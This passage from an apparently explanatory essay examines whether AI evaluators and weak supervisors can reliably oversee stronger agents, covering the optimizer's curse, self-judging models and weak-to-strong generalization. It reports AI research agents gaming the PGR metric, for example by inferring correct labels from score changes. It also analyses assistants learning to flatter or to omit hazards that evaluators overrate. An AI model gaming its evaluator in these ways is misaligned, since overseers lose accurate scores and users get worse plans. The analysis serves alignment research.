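The optimizer's curse applies to the world model's mistakes too. Take the earlier case of 100 drafts and an error spread of 1, and suppose half the error variance comes from Ruth's judgment and half from the world model. Removing all of Ruth's error leaves an error variance of 0.5. The winner's value rises from 1.77 to $2.51/\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 2.05, and its error falls from 1.77 to about 1.02. Sharing knowledge helps Ruth here, but she would get 2.51 if the world model made no mistakes either.

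Unlike the error in the objection, the assistant can't deliberately exploit this remaining error, because it doesn't know the error exists. Greater capability should also improve the world model, so the error on any given plan should shrink. But a more capable assistant may also consider stranger plans, for which the world model has less evidence.

Charles Foster and Rohin Shah discussed whether an agent would want to correct such mistakes. Foster had claimed that an agent aiming for high evaluations works against its own interests and should give up that aim on reflection. Shah replied that an agent can regard its evaluator as mistaken only if some other part of it has a view about what is good. Without such a part, the agent just wants a high score, whether or not the score is accurate. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much. He had been picturing an evaluator that predicts a plan's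 consequences and then scores them. An agent could find such an evaluator's predictions mistaken, but not its scores, because the scores define what the agent wants.

What Ruth's assistant aims for therefore matters even when it and the evaluator share all their knowledge. If it aims for a real outcome that the human model would score highly, it has a reason to phone the inspector's office and check the date. If it aims for the highest score for the plan itself, the wrong date suits it better, and Foster expected such an agent to study the predictor for further errors. It has no reason in either case to correct the human model's tendency to overrate compliments.

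Shah used the example of an AI that values diamonds to show the same difficulty in an agent with its own values. The AI might find a cheaper way to make diamonds that adds impurities, and would then have to decide how impure a diamond can be. Foster expected the AI to guard its concept of a diamond against mistakes, since it wants to make real diamonds by its own standard. Shah agreed, but the developers would still have to ensure that the AI's concept matched theirs.

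### Models that judge their own work

Using one network as both agent and evaluator seems to remove the need to transfer knowledge between them, but whether the evaluation uses that knowledge depends largely on what developers ask. If they ask the network what mark Ruth would give the oven plan, the right answer is nine. If they ask whether the plan is good, the network could mention the inspection.

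Research on this design grew out of earlier work on training with AI feedback. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues described self-rewarding language models, and Pan and colleagues reported that scores became inflated when the same model revised and judged its own answers. But in 2025, Simonds and colleagues improved a model's performance without an answer key by using reinforcement learning on the model's own rewards.

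In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) shows that a model can fail at judging its own answers even when it has the knowledge it needs. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model on those verdicts using direct preference optimization (DPO). After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

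When training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become noticeably more lenient, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. With a Gemma model in both roles, self-judging training made the judge more lenient in only three of five runs.

The Qwen3 model answered so few problems correctly because Zhou made it use a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the same network solved the problems as a judge, without looking at any proposed answer, it got 93% right. The evaluator was therefore much better at the task than the agent and still accepted most of its mistakes. How the judge worked made a large difference:

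| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 91% |
| Follows an instruction to recompute the answer | 72% |
| Writes down its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer, then compares | 1.0% |

The figures for recomputing and for writing an answer before judging both come from 128 of the test problems. A judge that reaches its answer independently, and accepts only an exact match, can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself, which was about 7% of the time. The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted 72% of the wrong answers, so seeing the proposed answer must have influenced its calculation. This suggests that an evaluator could know about the gas inspection and still overlook it when a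 fluent plan doesn't mention it.

Zhou also took the reward from the judge that solves problems without seeing the proposed answer. This judge prevented reward hacking, accepting none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share of chosen programs that worked. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, this excess fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

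If a fraction $a$ of the agent's answers is correct, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true rate by at most $1 - a$, so the maximum excess shrinks as the agent becomes more accurate. When Zhou allowed the 4-billion-parameter model to reason, its accuracy was about 84%, and the excess after training was only 0.09.

### Other models with the same blind spots

Using a different network as the judge should help if it makes different mistakes. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that models check the work of other model families more reliably than their own. But in Zhou's experiment, training the Qwen3 model against itself also made its wrong answers more convincing to other models. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring all three models to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

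Zhou attributes this to a blind spot the judges share, but most of the agreement follows from how lenient each judge was. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, and about 497 would have passed all three even if their mistakes had been independent. The evidence for shared errors is stronger on programming problems, where three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate independent mistakes would produce.

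When Zhou trained against three judges at once and rewarded only answers that all three accepted, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen3 judge that was not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

A model can also repeat its own mistakes without any judge. In majority-vote training, it answers each question many times and treats the most common answer as correct, so a mistake it makes often enough becomes the label. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested this method for three rounds on problems of intermediate difficulty. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.5% in the second round, then fell to 59.0%. By the end, the model had learned to solve 145 problems and lost 88 that it could previously solve. Another self-training method, STaR, which normally keeps only solutions that reach the known answer, lost more problems (106) but gained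 enough to finish at 60.6%. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only cause of the losses.

Zhou's remedy doesn't transfer directly to Ruth's assistant, because a plan for moving a bakery has no single answer to match. Before seeing the plan, the judge could instead list what any plan for the move has to deal with, such as deliveries, the landlord and permission to use the ovens. Zhou suggests committing to a rubric this way as future work. A judge that knows about gas inspections would then be more likely to include one, since no plan has yet drawn its attention elsewhere. But if the judge wrongly believes that the inspector is coming on Sunday, it would still pass the plan to start on Monday.

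## The analogy to weak models supervising stronger ones

Scaling the evaluator and giving it the agent's knowledge are ways to keep it from falling behind the agent. The remaining argument is that a weaker evaluator may be good enough, because strong models have outperformed the weak models that supervised them.

### From weak labels to a stronger model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as the teacher and a much larger one as the student:

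1. They trained the teacher on correct labels for a task and then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the student on the teacher's labels, without showing it any correct ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling, meaning what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The students outperformed their teachers in virtually every setting. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures by how much:

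$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In a small side experiment on recognizing images, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so the PGR was 0.42, or 42%. The main experiments covered three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Gap recovered with the best additions |
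|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Clearly more, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40% |

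On the language benchmarks, the improvement came from an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. In chess, it came from bootstrapping, in which the teacher trains a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on. The 30–40% result on preferences partly depended on stopping training at the best point, which Burns and colleagues could identify only because they had the correct labels.

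Predicting preferences is the task closest to a human model's job, and it had the poorest results in 2023. The best result since then is also on preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. After five days, the copies had recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods.

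One of their methods, which recovered 93%, compares each weak label with the student's internal activity and gives little weight to labels that conflict with it. This fits the explanation that Burns and colleagues favour, which is that the student already learned how to do the task in its earlier training, so the labels only have to specify which task to do.

The new methods didn't work everywhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the most effective method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. Another recovered 75% on maths but made coding worse, because it relied on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

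### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the improvement by what the student fails to copy. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels the misfit. Under certain conditions, they prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit},$$

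where the errors are average squared differences from the truth.

Suppose a teacher labels four plans for Ruth's move, and the student can only give the same mark to every plan with the same number of vans. The student fits the labels best by averaging them within each group:

| Plan | True worth | Teacher's label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two vans | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| B, two vans | 8 | 7 | 8 |
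| C, one van | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D, one van | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The teacher's error is 1.5, the misfit is 1, and the student's error is 0.5. The teacher's mistakes about the two-van plans cancel out. But the teacher overrates the one-van plans by one point on average, and the student learns to do the same. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar split in a mathematical model based on linear regression, where the student filters out much of the teacher's noise, but the teacher's structural deficiencies limit how well the student can do.

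The proof is geometric. Training selects the set of predictions closest to the teacher's labels, out of all those the student can produce. The theorem assumes that the student could also produce the correct answers, and that averaging any two functions it can learn gives another function it can learn. The lines from the student's predictions to the teacher's labels and to the correct answers then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher's labels to the correct answers is at least the sum of the squared lengths of those two lines.

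The averaging condition holds if training changes only the last layer of a network, but usually not if it changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and weakens this condition, but adds an error term. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that assuming the student can represent the truth doesn't explain why the student usually has to be larger than its teacher.

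### A student that can predict its teacher exactly

A student that could give each of the four plans its own mark would match the teacher's labels exactly, so both the misfit and the gain would be zero. Greater capacity can therefore remove the advantage the theorem describes.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the teacher's label into every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence term it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. In another test, they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, which no student could predict, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

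The student's accuracy also depends on how long it trains. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in its analysis of small image networks with plenty of data, where early training corrected wrong labels and further training could undo the benefit. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in simplified networks the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. Other stopping times and tasks give a smaller improvement or none.

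In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which is encouraging. But those students had no particular reason to be good at predicting their teacher, a small language model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting people because they learn from so much human text, so they might copy human mistakes more easily.

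Training a human model even rewards copying such mistakes, like Ruth's nine for the oven plan. Burns and colleagues found that judging a student by its agreement with its teacher can lead to a worse student. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student was most accurate on correct labels recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it agreed most with the teacher's labels.

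### Fitting labels and optimizing a score

Burns and colleagues don't claim that a weak human model could supervise a stronger assistant in the same way, though one might hope so. They measured only the accuracy of their reward models and left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. They say it is an open question whether a reward model with a high PGR would withstand optimization.

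A student learns from examples that somebody else chose, and training penalizes it for scoring a plan either higher or lower than the teacher does. An agent, however, writes the plans that the evaluator sees, and it earns more reward whenever the evaluator overrates one. An evaluator's scores can therefore work well for training a student but poorly as a reward for an agent, even if the evaluator makes the same errors in both cases.

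Suppose a weak human model scores 90% of drafts correctly and overrates a random 10% by three points, on the earlier scale where the true values have a standard deviation of 1. A student trained on its labels for a large, fixed set of drafts can't predict which ones it will overrate, so the best fit adds the average error, 0.3 points, to every draft's true value. The student therefore ranks the drafts in the right order, and its average squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.9 for the human model.

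Now suppose the weak model picks the best of 100 drafts and overrates ten of them. The best of those ten is worth 1.54 on average and scores 4.54, while the best of the other 90 scores only about 2.47. An overrated draft therefore wins more than 99% of the time, even though the model overrates only 10% of the drafts. Ruth gets a plan worth about 1.54 instead of the 2.51 that a perfect evaluator would have found.

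Reinforcement learning adds another problem if the errors are predictable. Suppose the overrated 10% are the drafts that compliment Ruth's bread. A student that learns this error is still wrong about only 10% of the drafts in the fixed set. But an assistant trained for a high score would start to compliment the bread in every draft, and the evaluator would then overrate them all. If the overrated drafts were the ones that ignore the inspection, every plan Ruth got would ignore it.

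Wen and colleagues' study contains both situations. The student learned from fixed weak labels and did better than its teacher, while the AI agents doing the research were trying to raise a score called the PGR and looked for flaws in how it was calculated. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct labels from whether the PGR rose. None of the human researchers had predicted these hacks.

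Anthropic disqualified the hacked entries it detected. But the AI researchers could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the 97% is the best of many scores and may be somewhat too high for that reason alone. The 94% on maths, a task that played no part in the search for the method, suggests most of the gain is real.

Experiments that train an agent against a judge give less support to the hopeful inference. Wang's policies barely became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues did better with a solver stronger than its judge, but they needed a trained critic to recover 45% of the gap and keep the solver's accuracy from falling.

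### A strong reward model trained on weak labels

Developers could combine the two arrangements by using weak labels to train a strong reward model and then training the agent against that. Burns and colleagues suggest this as a possible use of their methods. What happens to the weak model's errors depends on whether the strong reward model can predict them. With the same figures as before:

| Drafts that the weak model overrates | What the strong reward model learns | Best of 100 chosen by the weak model | Best of 100 chosen by the strong reward model |
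|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | To rank drafts correctly | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| The 10% that compliment the bread | To overrate compliments | 1.54 | 1.54 |

The extra step removes random errors, so it can improve on using the weak model directly. But it leaves the predictable errors, which are the ones an agent can learn to exploit by changing how it writes. Methods like the one that recovered 93% of the gap could also remove some predictable errors, if the strong model's knowledge contradicts them.

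The strong reward model can also make new errors on drafts unlike those the weak model labelled. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on preference data from other sources. One strong model was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its weak model on the dataset its training labels came from, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another dataset about harmful answers.

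Another student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset and a negative transfer score on a different one. A PGR this large means little, because dividing by a tiny gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling inflates it. If a teacher is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 80.1%, a student that reaches 81.5% has a PGR of 1,500%.

Le and colleagues had some success with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before it saw the weak labels. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on a new dataset. An agent in training would probably be a harder test, because all these tests used existing answers that were not optimized against the reward model.

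Accuracy also doesn't fully measure how well a reward model trains an agent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, such a model can do worse than a less accurate one, because learning depends on how far apart the scores are and accuracy measures only their order. So even if weak labels could train a reward model to the ceiling's accuracy, it wouldn't necessarily train an equally good agent.

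### Mistakes where the weak model is unsure

Average accuracy can also hide where a student's remaining mistakes fall. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes that a weak teacher could not notice. They trained strong models on a weak model's judgments of which of two answers was less harmful. In some runs they added a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for preferring harmful answers or extra training on helpfulness. They examined the cases that a student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it.

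The deception score is the share of these cases that the strong student knew and the weak teacher didn't. A model counted as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. When the students were reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the weakest model was the teacher. Scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger teachers, which supports the claim that a larger capability gap makes the damage harder to see.

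The word "deception" suggests more than the experiment shows. A very weak teacher knows few cases, so many of the student's mistakes will fall outside its knowledge whatever the student does. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that, as the student got larger, the deception score grew faster than the share of such cases. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation is that an unsure teacher's labels are weak or often wrong, so they do less to counter a conflicting goal.

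Yang and colleagues tried training only on labels that were correct and confident, but the deception scores didn't improve. The same explanation would fit this result, because removing the doubtful cases also removes any labels that would oppose the conflicting goal in those cases. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate strength lowered the scores, but much of the problem remained.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, compared training a strong model directly on the answers that a weak model preferred with the two-stage arrangement. In the latter, they trained a second reward model on the weak labels and then optimized the strong model against it. They measured the share of the strong model's mistakes in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model was unsure:

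| Dataset | Weak model's training | Strong model trained directly | Strong model optimized against a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Optimizing against a reward model gave the higher figure in all four comparisons, which is consistent with the objection. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which depends on how often a model is confident. The directly trained models' confidence varied less in every comparison, so they had fewer chances to be confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory because they cover only eight settings and one family of models. They tested the strong models on existing pairs of answers, so the figures don't show whether the models' own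 answers exploited the reward model.
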